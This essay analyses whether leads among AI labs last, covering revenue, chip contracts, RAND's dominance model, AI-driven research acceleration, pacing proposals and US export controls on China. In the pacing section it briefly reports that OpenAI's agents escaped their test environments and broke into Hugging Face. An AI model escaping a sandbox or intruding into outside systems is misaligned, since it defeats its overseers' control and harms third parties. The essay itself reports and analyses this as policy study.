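A successful demonstration changes which projects are worth paying for. Suppose a project costs $200 million and success would be worth $1 billion. A company that gives it a 10 percent chance expects to lose $100 million, so it doesn't start. Once a rival has succeeded, the company might put its chances at 80 percent without having learned anything about the method. Even if sharing the market halves the prize, it now expects to gain $200 million.

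One lab's success can prompt others to follow, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Cottier found an example in GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build a similar model, but they hadn't realised how useful it would be. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up its imitators more than sponsored compute or free software did, and Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers nobody else would have built such a model for another six months.

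A follower that knows details of the leader's method can spend less on the search. Suppose ten approaches look plausible, each costs $20 million to test, and only one works. On average, the leader will spend $110 million to find it, while a follower that has narrowed the list to three will spend $40 million. A follower that already knows the answer will spend $20 million. All of them then have to pay for the final run, which costs the same however much they know.

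Of everything the leader invests in, ideas spread most easily to competitors. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other companies working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10 percent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. The measure isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that a company benefits from others' research, though not nearly enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

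### How an early start can pay

The standard account of what a company gets for going first is a 1988 paper by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, *First-Mover Advantages*. They describe three mechanisms:

- **Technological leadership.** The pioneer learns from experience faster than its rivals, or protects its inventions with patents or secrecy.
- **Pre-emption of scarce assets.** It takes the best sites, suppliers or staff before anyone else wants them.
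- **Switching costs.** Customers have invested time or money in its product and would lose it by leaving.

Lieberman and Montgomery also explain why pioneers often lose. Latecomers can copy them cheaply, wait to see what customers want, and take advantage of changes in technology that pioneers are slow to accept.

### Revenue has gone to the better product

OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot and still has about a billion users, but by the spring of 2026 it had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Garicano and Saá-Requejo put its first quarter at $4.8 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for April to June. OpenAI's reported losses and margin imply revenue of about $6.7 billion in the same three months. The two companies may not count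 revenue the same way, but the difference is large.

OpenAI was also early in programming. GitHub Copilot, the first popular AI coding assistant, launched in 2021 on an OpenAI model. Anthropic's tools came years later but still won over the corporate market, as Landymore (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Now OpenAI is the one catching up. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes revenue growth of nearly 50 percent in three months to newer models and business products.

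Neither position has been very profitable. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The third-quarter loss was $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.50, and excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation. Epoch AI considers research costs the main reason AI companies lose money.

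Anthropic expected its first operating profit, about $559 million, in the second quarter and a return to losses later in the year. Its prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose. Cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, just as OpenAI's picked up.

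### How long a leader can charge more

A technological lead shows up in prices. DeepSeek and MiniMax each charged less than a twentieth as much as the competing American models. *DeepSeek is open-access and the next AI disrupter for radiology* and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* give the prices for OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models, and Garicano and Saá-Requejo give those for MiniMax and its American competitor.

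| Models | American price per million output tokens | Chinese price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | $10.00 | $0.28 | 36 |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | $60.00 | $2.19 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 | $25.00 | $1.15 | 22 |

The full version of o1 had been on sale for 46 days when R1 appeared at less than 4% of the price. In 2026 the gap could be even shorter. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people called a cut-price Opus, within a week of Claude Opus 4.6's release.

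Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter, so customers evidently did not consider cheaper models equivalent to its expensive ones. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking", but expected people to keep choosing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for important, skilled work.

A programming task that takes 100,000 output tokens costs $2.50 with Opus 4.6 and about 12 cents with MiniMax M2.5. If the programmer's time costs $100 an hour, Opus is the better buy if it saves a minute and a half. If the leading model loses its advantage, the customer no longer has a reason to pay the extra $2.38.

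A company can therefore charge a premium only while it stays ahead. OpenAI cut the price of its latest models to win business customers, which a company with a secure position wouldn't need to do.

Data from users should help a leader stay ahead, as it helped Google in search, but OpenAI has had more conversations to learn from than anyone else and still lost ground with businesses. User data may be more useful in coding, because tests show whether the work succeeded. Even there, the advantage depends on having users now rather than on being first, since a latecomer such as Cursor could still build a strong model around its own product.

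Anthropic apparently doesn't expect its lead to last by itself. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

### Chips and staff

Chips are the clearest case of a scarce asset that an early buyer can secure. Garicano and Saá-Requejo point out that Nvidia and TSMC ration their output instead of raising prices enough to match demand. A company with an old contract therefore pays much less than the chips are now worth. Newcomers face rising rental prices even for older chips, and they can't avoid this disadvantage by copying the leader.

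But suppliers reward early orders rather than early models, and they also want customers who can pay. Anthropic released its first chatbot after OpenAI and has since signed very large contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, at $518 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. The totals differ because each writer counts different things. At the April to June rate of revenue, they equal between 10 and 17 years of sales.

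Contracts of this size keep chips away from rivals as long as demand holds up. If demand falls short, Anthropic will have to pay for chips it can't use, and a follower could rent them cheaply. Buying early doesn't guarantee an advantage, as SpaceX found with Colossus 1.

Keeping people is harder still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay even junior researchers about $350,000 a year, but high pay doesn't stop people from leaving. Former OpenAI employees took years of experience with them when they founded Anthropic, and they are now OpenAI's strongest competitors. A rich latecomer can also hire experienced researchers away from the leading labs, although Meta's experience shows that hiring researchers is easier than getting them to work well together.

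### Do customers stay?

The evidence on whether customers really switch as easily as Garicano and Saá-Requejo argue is indirect, but most of it agrees with them.

Developers who adapt open models have switched quickly. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1 percent of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. Those figures count models, not money, and people who adapt free models have little tying them to a supplier. Something similar has happened on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account, where several of the most popular models are Chinese. But Epoch AI warns that most of Claude's customers probably don't use OpenRouter, which attracts the people most inclined to switch.

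Large companies take longer to switch suppliers because they have to test the new model, approve its security and retrain staff. Agents could make switching harder as businesses build more of their work around one supplier's tools. Even so, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among corporate customers within a few years, and OpenAI says its own business sales then doubled in one quarter. Some of that growth came from new customers and some from businesses that use both suppliers, so it doesn't measure switching directly, but it does show that neither company has a secure hold on the market.

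Individuals seem more loyal. ChatGPT has kept its huge audience through several periods when another company had the best model, probably because most people are satisfied with it and know its name. This is the best example in AI of an advantage from being first, but it hasn't yet brought in much money per person. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar per user.

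### Being early and being large

Anthropic's history helps separate the benefits of being first from those of being large, because it came later than OpenAI and is now about as large. It has chip contracts, well-paid staff, corporate customers and data from those customers' use of its tools, and it did not have to be first to get them. It needed a very good model, and then enough revenue and capital to build on that success.

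Fewer benefits came specifically from being first: a few months of high prices after each advance, ChatGPT's fame, and early chip contracts. However, a company can sign early chip contracts without having the best model.

A lead of a few months is also worth more to a larger company, because the earnings from it grow with the number of customers the company can serve, while the cost of the search stays the same. If being first costs an extra S and the lead lasts L months, the company must earn at least S / L more profit per month during the lead than it would as a follower to break even.

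If S is the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on search in 2024 and L is seven months, Epoch AI's average for how far Chinese models lag, the lead has to bring in about $650 million a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.8 billion a month in the spring of 2026, so a company of that size would need extra profit equal to 17 percent of its revenue. That is at least conceivable, though search costs have surely risen since 2024. A company with a tenth of the revenue would have $380 million a month and couldn't recover the cost even if all of it were profit.

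## Does a lead grow once AI does the research?

A lead of six to nine months would be worth far more if it grew by itself. Some forecasters expect this to happen because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. The argument has four steps:

1. Better models speed up AI research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next.
2. The leader has the best models and the most chips to run them on.
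3. The leader's research therefore speeds up before anyone else's.
4. While followers still work at the old pace, the leader builds even better models, which speed up its research again.

People call this loop recursive self-improvement. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, predicted that an advantage in compute would probably "generate a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when China's chipmakers will still be catching up.

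How much the lead grows depends on when the follower's research speeds up too. Suppose a follower is 7 months behind and AI doubles the leader's pace today. Call the amount that models used to improve in a month an "old month" of progress. Over the next year the leader advances by 24 old months, and the outcome depends on the follower:

| Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in old months | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time until the follower reaches the leader's level |
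|---|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 19 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| Doubles in 7 months, at the level where the leader's pace doubled | 14 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Doubles immediately | 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

In the middle case, the follower is still 7 months behind, but each of those months now brings twice as much progress. The gap in capability can therefore double while the published lag stays the same.

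### RAND's model of lasting dominance

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, modelled when a temporary lead turns into lasting economic dominance. In the model, a leading and a following bloc produce the same good using capital, human workers and AI that can replace any worker. Three gaps between them change over time: the quality of their AI (Δx), how widely they use it (Δz) and their stock of AI hardware (Δh). All are on a logarithmic scale. Once the leader's head start has faded, they follow these equations:

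dΔx/dt = λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = μ Δy + λ_h Δh

Δy is the income gap, which equals Δx + Δz when investment responds quickly and hardware isn't scarce. A negative λ means a gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. At λ_x = −0.14, half of the quality gap closes in about five years. The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it (β), better AI spreads further through the economy (ρ), and extra income buys more chips (μ). A shortage of chips slows the spread (τ).

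The income gap can keep growing in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** If λ_x is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower, and the quality gap feeds itself.
- **Development flywheel.** Even if every gap tends to close, use and quality can push each other up faster than copying pulls them down. This happens when βρ > λ_x λ_z. In Sytsma's example, β and ρ are 0.9 and both λs are −0.2, so the comparison is 0.81 against 0.04.
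- **Hardware moat.** When chips are scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of them, learn from using them and earn more again. The condition is βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ).

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. "Fast" and "slow" describe how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
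|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes the gap after 20 years larger but hardly changes whether the gap closes, because in the equations even a tiny lead grows forever if the feedback is strong enough. A plain-language summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap through an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years by the other routes.

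These percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, had a positive λ_x and therefore assumed an intelligence explosion. About 78 percent of those runs (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did, 80 through the hardware moat and two through the flywheel. The result therefore depends mostly on whether λ_x is positive, which nobody has measured.

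Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from a forecast that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma assumed that half of this progress affects the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts after followers have copied what they can. With software progress of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, that gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and the result would be zero if followers copied everything.

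The flywheel also looks weak in practice, since OpenAI's larger audience didn't keep it ahead of Anthropic. Sytsma acknowledges several other simplifications. The model assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, leaves out alliances and third countries, and measures income rather than military power. If followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

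Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. A strong package of measures against the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Few followers could impose such measures. At present the leading country, the United States, restricts the follower's chips.

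### Followers can use the leader's models

Parker Whitfill, an economist, has questioned whether recursive self-improvement would protect a lead. Suppose GPT-6 helps OpenAI build GPT-7, which then helps it build GPT-8. A follower could pay to use GPT-8 and have it help build GPT-9. The follower would then be ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and Whitfill asks whether the company has any legal or technical way to do so.

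This would be harder to police than distillation. A company that trains its own model on millions of Claude's answers leaves a recognisable pattern, but a request to fix an experiment's code looks like any other programming job. The models on sale are also increasingly useful for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, found that their research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

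The usual reply is that leaders can keep their best models for themselves and sell weaker or narrower ones. They already do this temporarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If research ran twice as fast, a delay of three and a half months would be worth seven months of progress at the old pace. Leaders also run models on a scale that customers can't afford. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use 10,000 times as much compute on their AIs as the public does.

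A company that keeps a model private loses sales, though, and gains little if a rival sells something just as good. A single company far ahead of everyone else could hold back its best model for a long time, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that each has a strong reason to release early.

Secrets can also leak. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describing the deletions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that rivals could use its methods if they learned them. Parrack calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or copy the methods behind them overnight, and warns that the companies are not on course to keep out a determined government. But a follower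 that stole a model would still need chips to run it as a researcher.

### Research also needs experiments

A company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and large tests take a lot of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the extreme case, in which compute alone limits the discovery of better algorithms. In that case, adding human or AI researchers doesn't speed up discovery, so AI can't set off runaway progress through better software alone.

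Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a less extreme formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast without more chips, a company would need 66 times the labour. With the same labour and ten times the chips, progress is 2.8 times as fast.

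More code doesn't necessarily mean much faster research either. Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this point about Anthropic's large increase in code output. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant. The other half, spent on choosing ideas and interpreting results, takes as long as before, so the researcher finishes at most twice as many projects.

A shortage of compute makes runaway progress less likely, but it doesn't help followers. If experiments are the bottleneck, the leader can run more of them, and followers can't make up the difference by renting the leader's models. The lead would then last as long as the compute gap does, but automating research would add little to it.

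### How much AI is speeding up research

Within two months, Google DeepMind gave two different impressions of how much AI was speeding up its research. The contents page of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, lists the finding "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also says that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. On 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remarks to the Financial Times and adds that Kavukcuoglu linked recursive self-improvement to the company's better position against its rivals.

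The two statements can both be true. Press reports of the interview use a loose definition, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. AI could help a lot with those tasks even if the whole process, including the wait for experiments, takes almost as long as before. The research may also have sped up between the two statements. But the safety report is better evidence, because it assesses the speed of research directly, while an executive explaining a run of successful releases has a reason to sound impressive.

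METR's assessment of Anthropic is much more detailed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

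METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

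Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR also drew on evidence that outsiders can't check, so its judgement is harder to assess, though not necessarily wrong.

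METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this figure and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli objects that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company also has reason to buy more chips for experiments, so they can test their ideas without waiting. Tadepalli calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50 percent when this extra compute is counted separately. A rough check with the formula gives a similar answer. If labour and compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 is 44.

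This matters for followers because they can rent some of the AI labour but can't easily get the chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so a follower that matched its use of AI in research would probably still fall behind in experiments.

The figures are close to Anthropic's own limit. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI and not extra compute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI hadn't yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible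 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has since passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private evidence. Tadepalli's argument makes the conclusion less certain, because the definition excludes progress from extra compute.

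A lead needn't grow quickly even if the pace doubles. Replacing the 4 in Sytsma's calculation with 2 gives a λ_x of 0.175. If only the leader had the speed-up and a quarter of it survived copying, the quality gap would double about every four years through this feedback alone. That is a long time for a company with a seven-month lead, though not for a country.

No comparable study of a Chinese developer exists, so nobody knows how much faster the followers' research has become. The published lags can't settle this either, because a lag can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. In the middle row of the table at the start of this section, the lag stays at seven months while the gap doubles.

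### What a lead can be used for

Even a growing lead is useful only if the leader can do something with it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises Dario Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it isn't clear that the United States would still control it.

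Amodei himself has called for using some of the lead to slow down, as have Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The Institute for Progress reports that in July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

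Parrack asks whether the United States can pace its frontier research without losing too much ground to China. Pacing means deliberately running this research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for R&D, while they continue to sell and use their models. Parrack thinks the United States can do this because its main advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, which matters much more than its lead of a few months in models.

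Part of the argument is that companies may progress faster if they don't work at full speed. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Slower research would also give companies time to secure their models, which is a good use of a lead if they would otherwise lose it to theft.

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute because researchers and experiments interfere with one another. At equal capability, the American developer could match the Chinese one's pace with less than a third of its own R&D compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

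More chips also mean more AI workers. If China put half of its compute into R&D and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). If five American companies each matched China's entire R&D effort separately, the ratio would fall only to 13.

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing with each other. This would remove most of the advantage over any single company, since all of China had only slightly more compute than OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. But China would have to take chips from its other companies and their customers, and American companies could respond by pooling some of their own chips.

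Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly. If the national ratio fell from 9:1 to 3:1, the possible advantage in research speed would fall from threefold to 1.7-fold under the square-root rule. New chips take time to make and install, so the United States could probably see some of this coming and speed up again. Smuggled or rented chips would be harder to notice.

The remaining objection, that the United States might lose its lead by accident, seems the most serious because estimates of the lead are so poor. Kimi K3 is between one and six months behind, depending on the test. A government that thought it had a seven-month lead and used five months of it could find that it had only had four and was now behind, just when being behind had become more harmful. The advantage in research speed that Parrack describes would help it recover, but only if the follower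 hadn't already gained a large boost from better models.

A single company would find it harder to slow down than a country would. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would soon lose business to OpenAI and Google, whatever happened in China. Proposals for pacing therefore apply to all the leading companies at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check this, and then shift much of it away from improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

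Slowing the leader may slow its followers as well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if the US slowed down, China would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The more the followers depend on the leader, the less of its lead it loses by slowing down.

China might not agree to slow down too. Anthropic argues that talks on safety are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its compute advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, objects that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States would need to threaten to restrict trade. A large lead gives the United States more to offer in such a deal, but makes China less willing to accept one that preserves that lead.

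## What happened when access was restricted

The US government has limited China's access to AI chips since 2022, and American companies have increasingly tried to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. If developers need a lot of compute and a stronger model to learn from in order to compete, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as these restrictions tightened. The restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on this question, but Chinese companies could get around most of them until recently.

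### Chip controls before November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first controls on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia instead sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises this focus on connections and adds that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips.

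BIS stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. In December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent fee. A month later BIS dropped its presumption against such sales and began reviewing them case by case.

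BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Hardly any arrived, so the approvals did not test what more chips would do for Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the government's records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing's own limits on imports are one reason.

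The 879,000 missing H200-class chips would have added over 40 percent to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, because the H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. The five American companies with the most chips would then have owned about five times as much compute as China, instead of seven times as much.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips that Nvidia could not sell it in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described renting as a "path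 of least resistance" around the controls.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close that path. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, that is

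1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

so the limit is equal to about 750 H100s.

A developer with 750 chips can do serious research but has far too few to train a new frontier model. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 chips would take about five months to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, and Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters. Renting 700 chips in each of ten places and connecting them with a method such as DiLoCo would probably not get around the rule, because it treats data centres as one if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

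The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so some Chinese developers may keep their rented chips until mid-February 2027. It isn't clear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales, and BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

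The rental market offers an early hint that the rule is having an effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, though falling technology shares may also have reduced demand. If American developers rent the chips instead, the rule will widen the compute gap by giving them more compute as well as leaving Chinese developers with less.

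### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had planned to release it in November. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

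The chip rule can't be why Z.ai missed November, since a release that month would have required finishing most of the training before the rule existed. Distillation safeguards are a more plausible cause, because without a stronger model's answers Z.ai has to create more training examples itself. But the model's size could also have caused the delay, as GLM-5.5 is about four times larger than any model Z.ai has released. Large training runs go wrong at American companies too, as OpenAI's delays show.

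Moonshot is worried mainly about chips. It has been releasing a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. Reuters' sources said the company expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest. It also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3.

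A longer interval would increase Moonshot's lag even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Suppose that every major Kimi model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out:

| Time between releases | Lag on release day | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 17 months | 11 months |

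Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro, which take much less compute than a new model, would reduce these averages. China's national lag would grow less than Moonshot's if another Chinese company released a strong model in the meantime.

Moonshot also found a partial way around the safeguards by switching to Google and Meta models for distillation after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Two companies can evidently make distillation harder, but they can't end it while others sell models that are nearly as good.

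Some people in the Chinese industry already think the gap is growing. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, asks why American models have pulled ahead again after Chinese ones had come within months of them. No Chinese model is in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 47. 祁 concedes that K3.1 Pro ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, but considers the new tests better because they include more long, difficult work. 祁 attributes the renewed American lead partly to American companies using AI to improve AI, and partly to their efforts to stop their models' abilities from spreading.

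The fall from fourth to twelfth is weak evidence of a widening gap, because both the tests and the competing models changed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro before the November rule, so neither ranking can show the rule's effect.

### Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

China's chipmakers surprised American officials in September 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The American controls had set a limit of 14 to 16 nanometres, and smaller features let a manufacturer fit more circuitry on a chip. But making good phone chips doesn't prove that a country can make millions of good AI chips. An AI chip is much larger than a phone processor, so defects ruin a larger share of them, and it needs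 a lot of fast memory.

Chinese chips' 41 percent share of the domestic market in 2025 is also less impressive than it sounds, because American and Chinese restrictions both kept Nvidia's products out. Local manufacturers can gain a large share of a market that still has too few chips. Moonshot's use of Nvidia chips abroad suggests that in the first half of 2026 it either couldn't get enough Chinese chips or didn't find them good enough for its most important work.

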